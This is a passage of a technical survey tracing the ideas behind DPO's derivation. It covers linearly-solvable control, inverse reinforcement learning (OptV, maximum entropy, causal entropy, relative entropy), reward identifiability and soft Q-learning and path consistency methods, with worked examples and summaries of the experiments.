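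The identity also depends on the KL divergence. In their 2012 paper, Dvijotham and Todorov replaced it with Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter $\alpha$ that includes the KL divergence as a special case. The parameter determines how strongly the controller avoids variable costs. The formula $u^\ast \propto p\exp(-v)$ still holds, but the relation between $v(x)$ and $G(x)$ changes. At $\alpha = 1$, their equation for the cost-to-go gives $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$ in the two-state example, and the identity would then give a state cost of 0.32 instead of 0.2. Such errors vary from state to state and can accumulate along a path. A closed form for the policy therefore doesn't guarantee that the log-ratios of a sequence add up to its reward.

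### Recovering costs from behaviour

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, used the same equations to infer costs from an expert's behaviour. They assumed that the passive dynamics were known and that an optimal controller had produced a record of moves from $x_n$ to $x'_n$. Since $u^\ast$ depends on the costs only through $v$, so does the probability of the record. Apart from terms that don't involve $v$, its negative logarithm is

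$$L(v) = \sum_n\Big[v(x'_n) + \log\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x_n)\exp(-v(x'))\Big].$$

Minimising $L$ lowers the cost-to-go of states that the expert moved to and raises that of the alternatives. $L$ is convex in $v$, because it is the sum of a linear function and log-sum-exps, so any local minimum is global. It isn't convex in $z$, and the authors found that fitting $z$ was slower and sometimes got stuck. Computing $L$ requires only the number of times the expert left and arrived in each state. If the expert in the two-state example chose the lower-cost state 731 times out of 1,000, the fitted costs-to-go would differ by $\log(0.731/0.269) \approx 1$.

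One further formula gives the state cost:

$$q(x) = v(x) + \log\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x)\exp(-v(x')).$$

In the example, this is $0.580 + \log 0.684 = 0.2$. Dvijotham and Todorov called the method OptV. A variant, OptQ, fits $q$ directly. This is also a convex problem, but OptQ is much slower because each new guess of $q$ requires solving for the best behaviour again. They showed that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, published in 2008, is a special case of OptQ with uniform passive dynamics.

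Dvijotham and Todorov described OptV as the first inverse method that avoids solving the forward problem. That may be true in machine learning, but Hotz and Miller had avoided it in economics 17 years earlier. The OptV paper cites no economists. Both methods estimate values first, then compute the rewards. OptV adds nonuniform passive dynamics and estimates all the values in a single convex fit.

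Dvijotham and Todorov also say that the expert's policy determines the costs uniquely, unlike in ordinary decision processes. This is because they assume that costs depend only on the current state, which rules out most reward shaping, since shaping usually makes the cost depend on the next state as well. Text is an exception because each partial text contains its whole history. The current state therefore determines the previous one, and a shaping term can be written as a cost of the current state. For instance, a model might receive an extra half point for the token *p* and half a point less for whatever token follows it. The total reward of every response and the optimal policy stay the same, so the log-ratios in a language model don't determine how the reward is divided among tokens.

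### The experiments

The first test used grid worlds with obstacles, in which a move succeeds 90% of the time. These are ordinary decision processes, so Dvijotham and Todorov first had to approximate them with problems of Todorov's kind. They compared OptV with three earlier methods, giving each one the expert's exact visit frequencies, as if there were infinite data. OptV was the fastest at every grid size, and its estimated value function was close to the true one. OptQ produced the same result but took about 20 times as long. Two of the earlier methods recovered the expert's policy exactly but didn't recover its costs. The policy from OptV had a cost 6% above the optimum on the smallest grid, of size 9, and 0.3% above it at size 40.

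In the second test, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and stop it there. OptV recovered the optimal policy almost exactly, with an average cost of 13.06, against 41.15 and 57.21 for two earlier methods. The comparison favours OptV because the problem belongs to the class it assumes and the other methods were limited to a coarse grid of actions.

A third, more realistic test used 12,000 observed moves of a pendulum that had to swing at constant speed. OptV did quite poorly when it estimated a separate value for every state. It recovered the value function quite accurately when it instead represented it with ten bell-shaped functions whose positions and widths adapted to the data.

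### Unseen states and new dynamics

The poor result with limited data follows from the formula for $L$. If the expert could have moved to a state but never did, raising that state's cost-to-go always makes the record more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. Todorov left such states blank in his 2009 map of inferred costs-to-go. Ha and Choi (2016), in *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets*, note that limited demonstrations can't determine the values of all states, and that the optimisation becomes intractable with many states. They grouped states into broader regions and refined the estimate where the expert spent the most time.

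Another weakness appears when the dynamics change. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that a learned value function may only work under dynamics like those it came from, while a reward function can be used to find a new policy under different dynamics. In the two-state example, suppose the passive probability of the lower-cost state falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The cost of the current state remains 0.2, but its cost-to-go rises from 0.580 to 1.041, so a controller that still used the old value would enter that state too often.

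OptV returns $q$, so a user can use it to solve the new problem, as long as the estimate of $q$ is accurate. The log-ratio at a single step is less useful on its own, because it contains $V(x') - V(x)$ as well as the reward, and $V$ depends on the old dynamics.

Osa and colleagues add that value functions may be harder to approximate than rewards in continuous spaces. Dvijotham and Todorov had argued in 2010 that learning the costs first doesn't avoid this difficulty, because earlier inverse methods still need to represent a value function or policy when they solve the forward problem.

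### The same formula in policy search

Researchers in robot learning derived the closed-form optimum by asking how far a policy should change in one update. In their setting, the reference is the policy that collected the latest data, and the rewards are known.

In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) wanted a robot to learn without trying random policies, which can damage it. They built on an earlier method by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. The robot tries actions from its current policy, converts each reward into a positive weight, and refits the policy to those actions, giving more influence to actions with larger weights. If the weight is $\exp(r/\beta)$, the refitted policy approaches $\pi_{\text{old}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, given enough samples and a sufficiently flexible policy. In the three-response example with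 $\beta = 1$, these weights turn the reference policy into the optimal policy from section 1. The regression doesn't require computing $Z$, because multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the best fit. Peters and Schaal reported that their algorithm learned smoothly and worked well on complex robots.

Peters, Mulling and Altun (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, argued that large policy updates lose information from earlier experience, which leads to premature convergence and implausible solutions. They therefore limited the KL divergence between the new distribution of state-action pairs, $d_{\text{new}}$, and the observed one, $d_{\text{old}}$. The solution has the form

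$$d_{\text{new}}(s,a) \propto d_{\text{old}}(s,a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

The numerator is the right-hand side of the log-ratio identity. However, $V$ and $\beta$ come from a separate optimisation that enforces the KL limit and keeps the state frequencies consistent with the dynamics. The ratio also compares how often state-action pairs occur, not just how likely an action is in a given state.

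Dynamic policy programming, which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Vicenç Gómez and Hilbert Kappen published in 2012, applies the closed form repeatedly to an ordinary decision process, with each round's policy serving as the next round's reference. In its log-sum-exp form, the update can be rearranged into

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_k(s')\big] - V_{k+1}(s).$$

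The update in Azar's dynamic policy programming gives the log-ratio identity for discrete actions and stochastic environments, except that the two values come from successive iterations. Azar later led the work on IPO, an alternative to DPO. In 2014, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya built on dynamic policy programming to infer rewards with logistic regression.

If the reference moves after each round, then for a single decision, $k$ rounds multiply the original probabilities by $\exp(kr/\beta)$, which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. In the three-response example, two rounds at $\beta = 1$ produce the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$. The policy therefore becomes more deterministic with each round. This suits a robot that should end up with the best policy, but it removes the lasting pull towards a fixed reference that DPO relies on.

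Advantage-weighted regression, introduced by Xue Bin Peng and colleagues in 2019, applied Peters and Schaal's method with neural networks and stored data. It subtracts an estimate of the state's value from the observed return and weights the action by the exponential of this difference divided by $\beta$. An action therefore gets a large weight only if it did better than usual in that state. The policy again learns by weighted imitation. Peng and colleagues drop the normalising term $Z(s)$ from the weights. This leaves the relative weights of actions within a state unchanged, but it affects how much each state counts when the network lacks the capacity to fit them all exactly. Rafailov and colleagues cite this paper and the one by Peters and Schaal as sources for step 1.

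The table compares these methods with the four steps of DPO's derivation.

| Work | Step 1: closed-form optimum | Step 2: reward from log-ratio | Step 3: cancelling the partition function between two responses | Step 4: fitting the policy to comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todorov, 2006 and 2009 | Yes, at every decision | Yes, in product form | No | No |
| Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010 | Yes | Yes, used to recover costs | No | No; fits values to demonstrations |
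| Reward-weighted regression, 2007 | Yes, with exponential weights | No | No | No; fits the policy to weighted actions |
| Relative entropy policy search, 2010 | Yes, for state-action pairs | Implied by the formula, but unused | No | No |
| Dynamic policy programming, 2012 | Yes, with a moving reference | Implied by the update, but unused | No | No |
| Advantage-weighted regression, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No; fits the policy to weighted actions |

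The third column of steps is empty because none of these researchers had a reason to cancel $Z$. Dvijotham and Todorov could compute it by summing over a manageable number of next states, and weighted regression doesn't need it. But both kinds of regression need a numerical reward for every action, which people don't provide when they only say which of two responses is better.

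## 2008 to 2011: maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, an expert demonstrates a task and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified the main difficulty as degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every policy equally good. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by as much as possible.

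*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an imitator can perform well without finding the true reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as collisions and time spent in the middle lane. A policy's expected reward then depends only on its average feature totals, so a policy that matches the expert's averages has the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. But many policies and random mixtures of policies match the same averages.

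### The least committed distribution

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the probability distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy among those matching the demonstrator's average features. This distribution makes one path more probable than another only as far as matching those averages requires.

Let $f(\zeta)$ be the feature totals of a path $\zeta$, and $\tilde f$ the demonstrated averages. We want to maximise $-\sum_\zeta p(\zeta)\log p(\zeta)$ while the probabilities sum to one and the average of $f$ equals $\tilde f$. With a multiplier $\eta$ for the first constraint and multipliers $\theta$ for the second, setting the derivative for each path to zero gives

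$$-\log p(\zeta) - 1 - \eta + \theta\cdot f(\zeta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\zeta))}{Z(\theta)}.$$

The multipliers $\theta$ are the reward weights, and $\theta\cdot f(\zeta)$ is the reward of path $\zeta$. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is $e$ times as likely.

Suppose a driver has three routes, with zero, one and two left turns, and averages half a left turn per trip. The driver might take the first two routes equally often, or the first 75% of the time and the third 25%. Of the distributions with this average, the one with the greatest entropy gives the routes probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, which corresponds to a reward of −0.834 per left turn. A reward of zero no longer fits the data, because it would make the three routes equally likely and raise the average to one left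 turn.

Maximising entropy under these constraints is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations under the exponential formula. The average log-likelihood is $\theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own average of the features, so the gradient is

$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta p(\zeta)\,f(\zeta),$$

the demonstrated features minus the expected ones. In the example, training that starts from a weight of zero has a gradient of $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, which makes left turns less attractive. The gradient reaches zero at −0.834. With deterministic transitions, the problem is convex, so training can't get stuck at a local optimum.

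### Predicting taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained on a fifth of the rest, and tested on the remaining 7,403.

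| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax of ordinary Q-values, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under the costs from that softmax model | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

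The maximum-entropy model's predicted routes match about one percentage point more of the distance driven than the best alternative's, a small but statistically significant improvement. The gain in log-probability is larger. The maximum-entropy model gives the driver's actual route 2.9 times the probability that the other probabilistic model does, averaged on the log scale.

That other model chooses actions in proportion to $\exp(Q)$, where $Q$ is the ordinary value, which counts only the best continuation. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The two first roads have equal Q-values, so this model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third. The shared road's soft value is $\log 2$ higher because it leaves two routes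 open, so the driver takes it two thirds of the time.

A KL penalty can bring back the uneven split, because if the reference policy chooses evenly at every junction and the rewards are equal, the optimal policy also chooses evenly at every junction. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy described in section 1 are therefore equivalent only if every state offers the same number of actions, as it does in text.

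### The cost of the partition function

$Z(\theta)$ is a sum over every possible path. A trip through ten junctions with three exits each already has 59,049 of them. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing paths by working backwards from the destination. With deterministic transitions, the sum for each state is

$$Z_s = \exp(r(s))\sum_{s'}Z_{s'},$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states that the driver can reach next. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each turn, and a forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each road, from which the gradient follows.

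Every change in $\theta$ requires new passes for each destination, because each destination is a separate decision process. Even with this shortcut, Ziebart and colleagues limited the taxi experiment to a fixed class of reasonably good paths to save time. The method also needs a list of states and their transition probabilities, which are unavailable for a robot with continuous joint positions and unknown dynamics. For text, the transitions are known, but the number of states grows exponentially with length.

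Much of the following decade's work replaced this computation with methods that needed less compute. Guided cost learning (2016) estimated the normalising sum from paths sampled by a policy trained alongside the reward. Adversarial methods trained a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Inverse soft Q-learning (2021) learned a Q-function, whose normalising sum covers only the actions in one state.

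### Actions that can't depend on luck

For random transitions, the 2008 paper used an approximation that weights each path by $\exp(\text{reward})$ times the probability of its transitions. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another has a 1% chance of earning 10 and otherwise earns nothing. The approximation gives the gamble a weight of $0.01\,e^{10} + 0.99 \approx 221$ and the safe action a weight of $e \approx 2.7$, so the model predicts that the agent will gamble about 99% of the time, even though the gamble's expected reward is 0.1 and the safe action's is 1.

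Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced this error to the model's treatment of future states. The approximation describes an agent that can choose the outcome of a random event, subject to a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that outcome's probability. That would be reasonable for Todorov's controller, which can change the odds at a penalty, but not for a driver, who can't make a traffic light turn green.

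Causal entropy removes the error by measuring the randomness of each action given only the states and actions up to that point:

$$\sum_t H(a_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_t,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

Maximising it under the same feature constraints, with known transition probabilities, gives the soft value equations that Rust had used in 1987, without discounting, and the policy

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a)-V(s)).$$

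The model now predicts that the agent will gamble 29% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues proved that this policy minimises the worst-case prediction loss over all behaviours consistent with the demonstrated features.

One test compared the 2010 causal model with the earlier treatment of random transitions, using a pursuit game with three agents on a four-by-four grid. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better across six versions of the game. A second test used five noisy demonstrations of hovering in a helicopter simulator. Maximum margin planning did badly because no cost function made the imperfect flights optimal. The controller from the causal model did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost.

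Writing out $Q$ in this policy gives $\log\pi(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$, the log-ratio identity without a reference policy. Adding this up along a path with random transitions leaves

$$\text{total reward} - V(s_0) + \sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_{t+1})\Big).$$

The last sum measures how far the states that the agent reached fell short of expectations by chance. It is zero when transitions are deterministic, as they are for text, and the 2008 and 2010 models then coincide.

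### A reference distribution over trajectories

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the entropy with a KL divergence from a baseline. Let $B(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under some baseline policy. Their method finds the distribution $P$ closest to $B$ whose feature averages match the demonstrated ones to within a tolerance, which is larger when there are fewer demonstrations. The same calculation with multipliers gives

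$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,B(\tau)\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau)).$$

This is DPO's closed-form optimum with $\beta = 1$ and whole trajectories in place of responses.

Boularias and colleagues changed the method mainly so that it could work without a model of the environment. They estimate the expected features by sampling trajectories from any convenient policy $\pi$ and giving each one the weight

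$$\frac{B(\text{actions in }\tau)}{\pi(\text{actions in }\tau)}\exp(\theta\cdot f(\tau)).$$

The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels $Z$. If the samples come from the baseline, the weight is $\exp(\text{reward})$, which Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 to estimate the reward of the best policy for their language model.

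Boularias and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, using ten demonstrations. Both their method and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a learned transition model produced nearly optimal driving. On a 50-by-50 grid, the learned model was inaccurate because the starting positions were scattered. The maximum-entropy method missed the high reward at the goal, and the policy based on its reward function earned an average reward of zero. Their method, however, recovered a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and only ten sampled trajectories.

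Samples this small aren't enough for some problems. If one of 1,000 sampled trajectories has a reward 10 higher than the rest, it gets 96% of the total weight, so the estimate depends almost entirely on it. If the samples contain no good trajectory, reweighting can't produce one.

### What a policy reveals about its reward

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns each state a number, called its potential. Any other extra reward that depends on the states and action changes the optimal policy for some choice of transition probabilities and original reward. They gave the example of a simulated cyclist who received a reward for moving towards a goal but no penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in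 circles. If the extra reward comes from a potential and there is no discounting, the extra rewards over a full circle sum to zero.

The theorem holds because shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, as the course notes *Inverse RL* show. The soft values $Q$ and $V$ also both fall by $\Phi(s)$, so $\exp(Q-V)$ doesn't change.

For softmax policies, the converse is Magnac and Thesmar's result from section 2: rewards that lead to the same policy differ only by shaping. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose $r$ and $r'$ lead to the same policy, so that $Q - V = Q' - V'$. Let $\Phi = V - V'$. Since $r = Q - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, and likewise for $r'$,

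$$r'(s,a) - r(s,a) = Q' - Q - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V'(s') - V(s')\big] = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big] - \Phi(s).$$

A softmax policy reveals much more about the reward than a policy that always takes the best action. If a commuter always takes the bus, any reward that favours the bus will explain the choice, but the 80–20 split in section 2 determines the difference in reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) characterised all the rewards that lead to a given policy when the agent has an entropy bonus. They also showed that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine it up to a constant. In the same year, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues noted in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that little was known about which decision problems make rewards identifiable.

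The engine example from section 2 shows why a second discount factor helps. The three rewards that explained the superintendent's usual behaviour made different predictions for a bus's last month, when the future no longer counts. If he replaces 19% of old engines that month, as the first reward predicts, new and old engines must have equal potentials in the first reward's shaping term. Every reward that still fits therefore differs from the first by a constant.

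In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues described a further ambiguity in rewards that depend on the next state. The policy depends only on the average reward over the states that an action might lead to, so moving reward between those states without changing the average doesn't change the policy. This ambiguity doesn't arise in text generation, because each token leads to only one next state.

These results all assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. For example, doubling both the reward and $\beta$ leaves a softmax policy unchanged, so an observer with the wrong $\beta$ recovers a reward on the wrong scale. In *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture how people's preferences really relate to their behaviour. DPO's developers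 choose the language model's $\beta$, but DPO's implicit reward is still ambiguous up to a separate constant for each prompt and shaping within a response.

### Fitting the reward instead of the policy

Most of DPO's derivation follows from the formula of Boularias and colleagues. Taking logarithms gives $\theta\cdot f(\tau) = \log(P(\tau)/B(\tau)) + \log Z(\theta)$, which is step 2 for whole trajectories. Subtracting the equations for two trajectories removes $Z$.

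Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the formula in the opposite direction from DPO. Its adjustable parameters $\theta$ define the reward, which determines the distribution over trajectories. Every update of $\theta$ therefore changes the normalizer $Z$, and the user still has to solve a planning problem afterwards to get a policy. DPO's adjustable parameters define the policy, whose probabilities sum to one for any parameter values.

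Because the method learned from demonstrations alone, putting the parameters in the policy would have reduced it to plain imitation and lost the main benefit of the older approach. The taxi model could predict trips to any destination on the map because it was restricted to 22 reward weights. Ziebart and colleagues criticised an earlier route model because it had to learn separate action frequencies for each destination from very sparse data.

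Comparisons would have suited the maximum-entropy model well. If we know that a driver took one of two routes between the same places, the model gives the first a probability of

$$\frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1)+\exp(r_2)} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Fitting it to recorded pairs requires no partition function. The taxi records didn't come in pairs, so the likelihood of each trip had to take account of every other route that the driver could have taken.

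## 2016 to 2018: soft Q-learning and energy-based policies

By 2010, Ziebart and colleagues had the soft value equations, but solving them required a list of states and a model of how actions change the state. Between 2015 and 2017, several groups developed ways to learn soft values from experience instead, often with neural networks. Two of these groups trained a network with formulas that link values to the policy's log-probabilities, as DPO links rewards to them.

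### G-learning: a reference policy in the update

Christopher Watkins's Q-learning (1989) estimates the value of each action without a model of the environment. When an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ a little towards $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$.

Taking the maximum is a problem when the estimates are noisy, because it tends to pick an action whose estimate is too high by chance. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger of the two estimates is then 0.5 on average. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, replaced the maximum with the soft value $V(s')$ defined in section 1, which depends on a reference policy. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the average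 error in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.217. They called their algorithm G-learning, and they called $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the information cost of an action. The same log-ratio appears in DPO's implicit reward.

G-learning starts with a large $\beta$ and lowers it as evidence accumulates. (The paper's $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the one used here.) Early updates average over the reference policy's actions, and later ones are nearly the same as in ordinary Q-learning. The pull towards the reference policy therefore fades during training, as in dynamic policy programming.

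Fox and colleagues tested G-learning on a grid of 64 squares where the agent sometimes slips, averaging 100 runs of 250,000 updates each. When the cost of a move was noisy, G-learning estimated values more accurately and found better policies than the five alternatives they tried. They used a uniform reference policy throughout, but noted that a different one could encode the knowledge that moving into a wall is usually a mistake.

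### Energy-based policies

An energy-based model gives each outcome a probability proportional to $\exp(-\text{energy})$. Almost any function can serve as the energy, so these models can represent distributions with several separate peaks. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, used $-Q(s,a)/\beta$ as the energy of an action, where $Q$ is the soft Q-function. (They write $\alpha$ for $\beta$.) The policy is then

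$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(s) = \beta\log\int\exp\!\big(Q(s,a')/\beta\big)\,da'.$$

This version has an entropy bonus and no reference policy. It uses an integral instead of a sum because the actions, such as the forces a robot applies at its joints, are continuous.

Their algorithm, soft Q-learning, stores every step $(s,a,r,s')$ in a memory, draws steps from it at random, and adjusts the Q-network to reduce

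$$\tfrac12\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - r - \gamma V_{\bar\theta}(s')\big)^2.$$

$\bar\theta$ is an older copy of the parameters, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. Apart from the soft value, this is Q-learning with a neural network. The algorithm estimates the integral in $V$ by sampling actions and averaging $\exp(Q/\beta)$ divided by each action's sampling density.

Choosing an action is harder, because nobody can list all the possible forces and their probabilities. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a second network that takes the state and some random noise and outputs an action. Its training shifts each sampled action $a$ in the direction

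$$\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[\kappa(a',a)\,\nabla_{a'}Q(s,a') + \beta\,\nabla_{a'}\kappa(a',a)\big],$$

where $a'$ ranges over the network's other samples and $\kappa$ measures how similar two actions are. The first term moves the samples towards higher Q-values, and the second pushes them apart so that they spread over all the good actions. Without the second term, the network would settle on a single action per state. This is nearly what deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard method of the time, does.

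The experiments compared soft Q-learning with DDPG in situations with several good options. In one, a simulated snake earned a reward for swimming in either direction, with a larger reward beyond a finish line ahead of it. The snake ended up swimming forwards in every soft Q-learning run, compared with 80% of the DDPG runs. In another, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze with two similar-looking passages, one of them blocked. It chose the open passage in every soft Q-learning run, compared with 60% of the DDPG runs. Haarnoja and colleagues also used soft Q-learning to train the robot to run in any direction, then placed it in hallways. It adapted faster than a robot trained from scratch with DDPG. A robot pretrained with DDPG had committed to an arbitrary direction and adapted poorly.

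A language model doesn't need the second network, because its output layer already computes a softmax over the whole vocabulary. The difficulty would return if we treated a complete response as one action, since $V$ would then be $\beta\log Z(x)$.

### Turning a policy into a Q-function

Q-learning estimates values and derives a policy from them, while policy gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) showed that the two approaches can make the same updates under a KL penalty towards a reference policy.

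They began with a one-step problem, as in DPO's derivation. Let $q_\theta(a)$ be a network's estimate of the average reward for action $a$. The best policy for these estimates is the closed-form optimum, $\pi_\theta(a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp\big((q_\theta(a)-v_\theta)/\beta\big)$, where $v_\theta$ is $\beta\log Z$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$q_\theta(a) = v_\theta + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

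This is step 2 of DPO's derivation, for an estimated reward and with a general reference policy.

Schulman and colleagues then substituted this expression into the loss $\tfrac12(q_\theta(a)-r)^2$, which fits the estimate to an observed reward. Its gradient becomes

$$\big(\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a) + \nabla v_\theta\big)\left(v_\theta + \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - r\right).$$

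When the actions come from $\pi_\theta$ itself, the expected gradient has two parts. One is $-\beta$ times the gradient of the KL-regularised objective, so reducing the loss improves the policy. The other fits $v_\theta$ to the average reward minus the KL penalty. The same argument works for sequences, where $Q_\theta(s,a) = V_\theta(s) + \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)$. A policy therefore determines its soft Q-function up to a term that depends only on the state. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q* (Richemond, 2017) gives a shorter argument based on convex duality. That argument is rigorous for the one-step case and heuristic in general.

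The equivalence holds only on average and for a particular balance between the two parts. With the usual setting of $\beta = 0.01$ on Atari games, that balance requires a weight of 100 on the value error, while practitioners normally use about 0.5. Schulman and colleagues found that this weight made learning unstable, but they still built a Q-learning method that learned in much the same way as a standard policy gradient method.

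Another of their Atari tests compared an entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. The two are equivalent for tasks of fixed length, but Atari games vary in length, and the entropy bonus is larger by a constant at each step, which makes longer games more attractive. In two runs per game, the entropy version seemed slightly better than ordinary Q-learning and the KL version was worse. Text responses also vary in length, so the two aren't interchangeable for text either, unless the constant is subtracted.

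### Path consistency learning

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the link between values and log-probabilities into a training objective. For an entropy bonus and deterministic transitions, the optimal policy satisfies

$$V(s) - \gamma V(s') = r(s,a) - \beta\log\pi^\ast(a\mid s).$$

Along a path of $d$ steps, the intermediate values cancel:

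$$V(s_0) - \gamma^d V(s_d) = \sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t\big[r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\log\pi^\ast(a_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

This holds for any sequence of actions, regardless of how they were chosen. Nachum and colleagues wrote that earlier work had not stated such a relation for all action sequences. But Todorov's 2009 path formula is an undiscounted version with a reference policy, for problems in which the controller chooses the next state.

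They also proved the converse, that a policy and a value function are both optimal if they satisfy the one-step relation for every state and action. Their algorithm, path consistency learning (PCL), therefore trains a policy network and a value network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the path equation. If the right-hand side is larger, the path has gone better than the networks imply, and the update makes its actions more likely.

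The log-probabilities let PCL learn from old data over many steps at once. Ordinary Q-learning can't do this reliably, because the rewards that follow a bad action are a poor estimate of the value of acting well. In PCL, a bad action has a low probability under the optimal policy, so $-\beta\log\pi^\ast$ is large and makes up for the lost rewards.

In the three-response example from section 1, we can replace $\log\pi$ with $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, treat each response as a complete path, and start from the reference policy. With the correct soft value of 1.143, the right-hand side minus the left is −0.143 for A, −1.143 for B and 0.857 for C. Each difference equals the response's log-ratio under the optimal policy, which is how much its log-probability has to change from the reference policy.

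In a variant called unified PCL, one network estimates $Q$, and both the policy and $V$ are calculated from it. Nachum and colleagues compared both versions of PCL with A3C, a policy gradient method that also learns values, and with a form of deep Q-learning. They used a random decision tree 20 levels deep and small programming-like tasks, such as reversing a string or adding numbers written in base three. PCL was about as good as A3C on the simplest tasks and clearly better on the harder ones, and it beat deep Q-learning on all of them. Unified PCL was slightly worse than the two-network version on simple tasks but competitive or better on hard ones. Adding ten expert demonstrations to the stored data greatly improved results on the hardest tasks. Because these problems were small and had short sequences, the results did not show whether the method would work for a large language model.

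*Trust-PCL* (2017) extended PCL's path relation to include a KL penalty, with an earlier version of the policy as the reference. On simulated control tasks, it achieved higher rewards with less data than TRPO, the predecessor of PPO.

### DPO's margin from two paths

With a reference policy and $\gamma = 1$, the path relation for a complete response becomes Todorov's path formula from section 3: $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the response is $r(x,y) - V(x)$. The log-ratios of the tokens add up to the log-ratio of the response only because there is no discounting. Subtracting the same formula for a second response removes $V(x)$:

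$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^\ast(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^\ast(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

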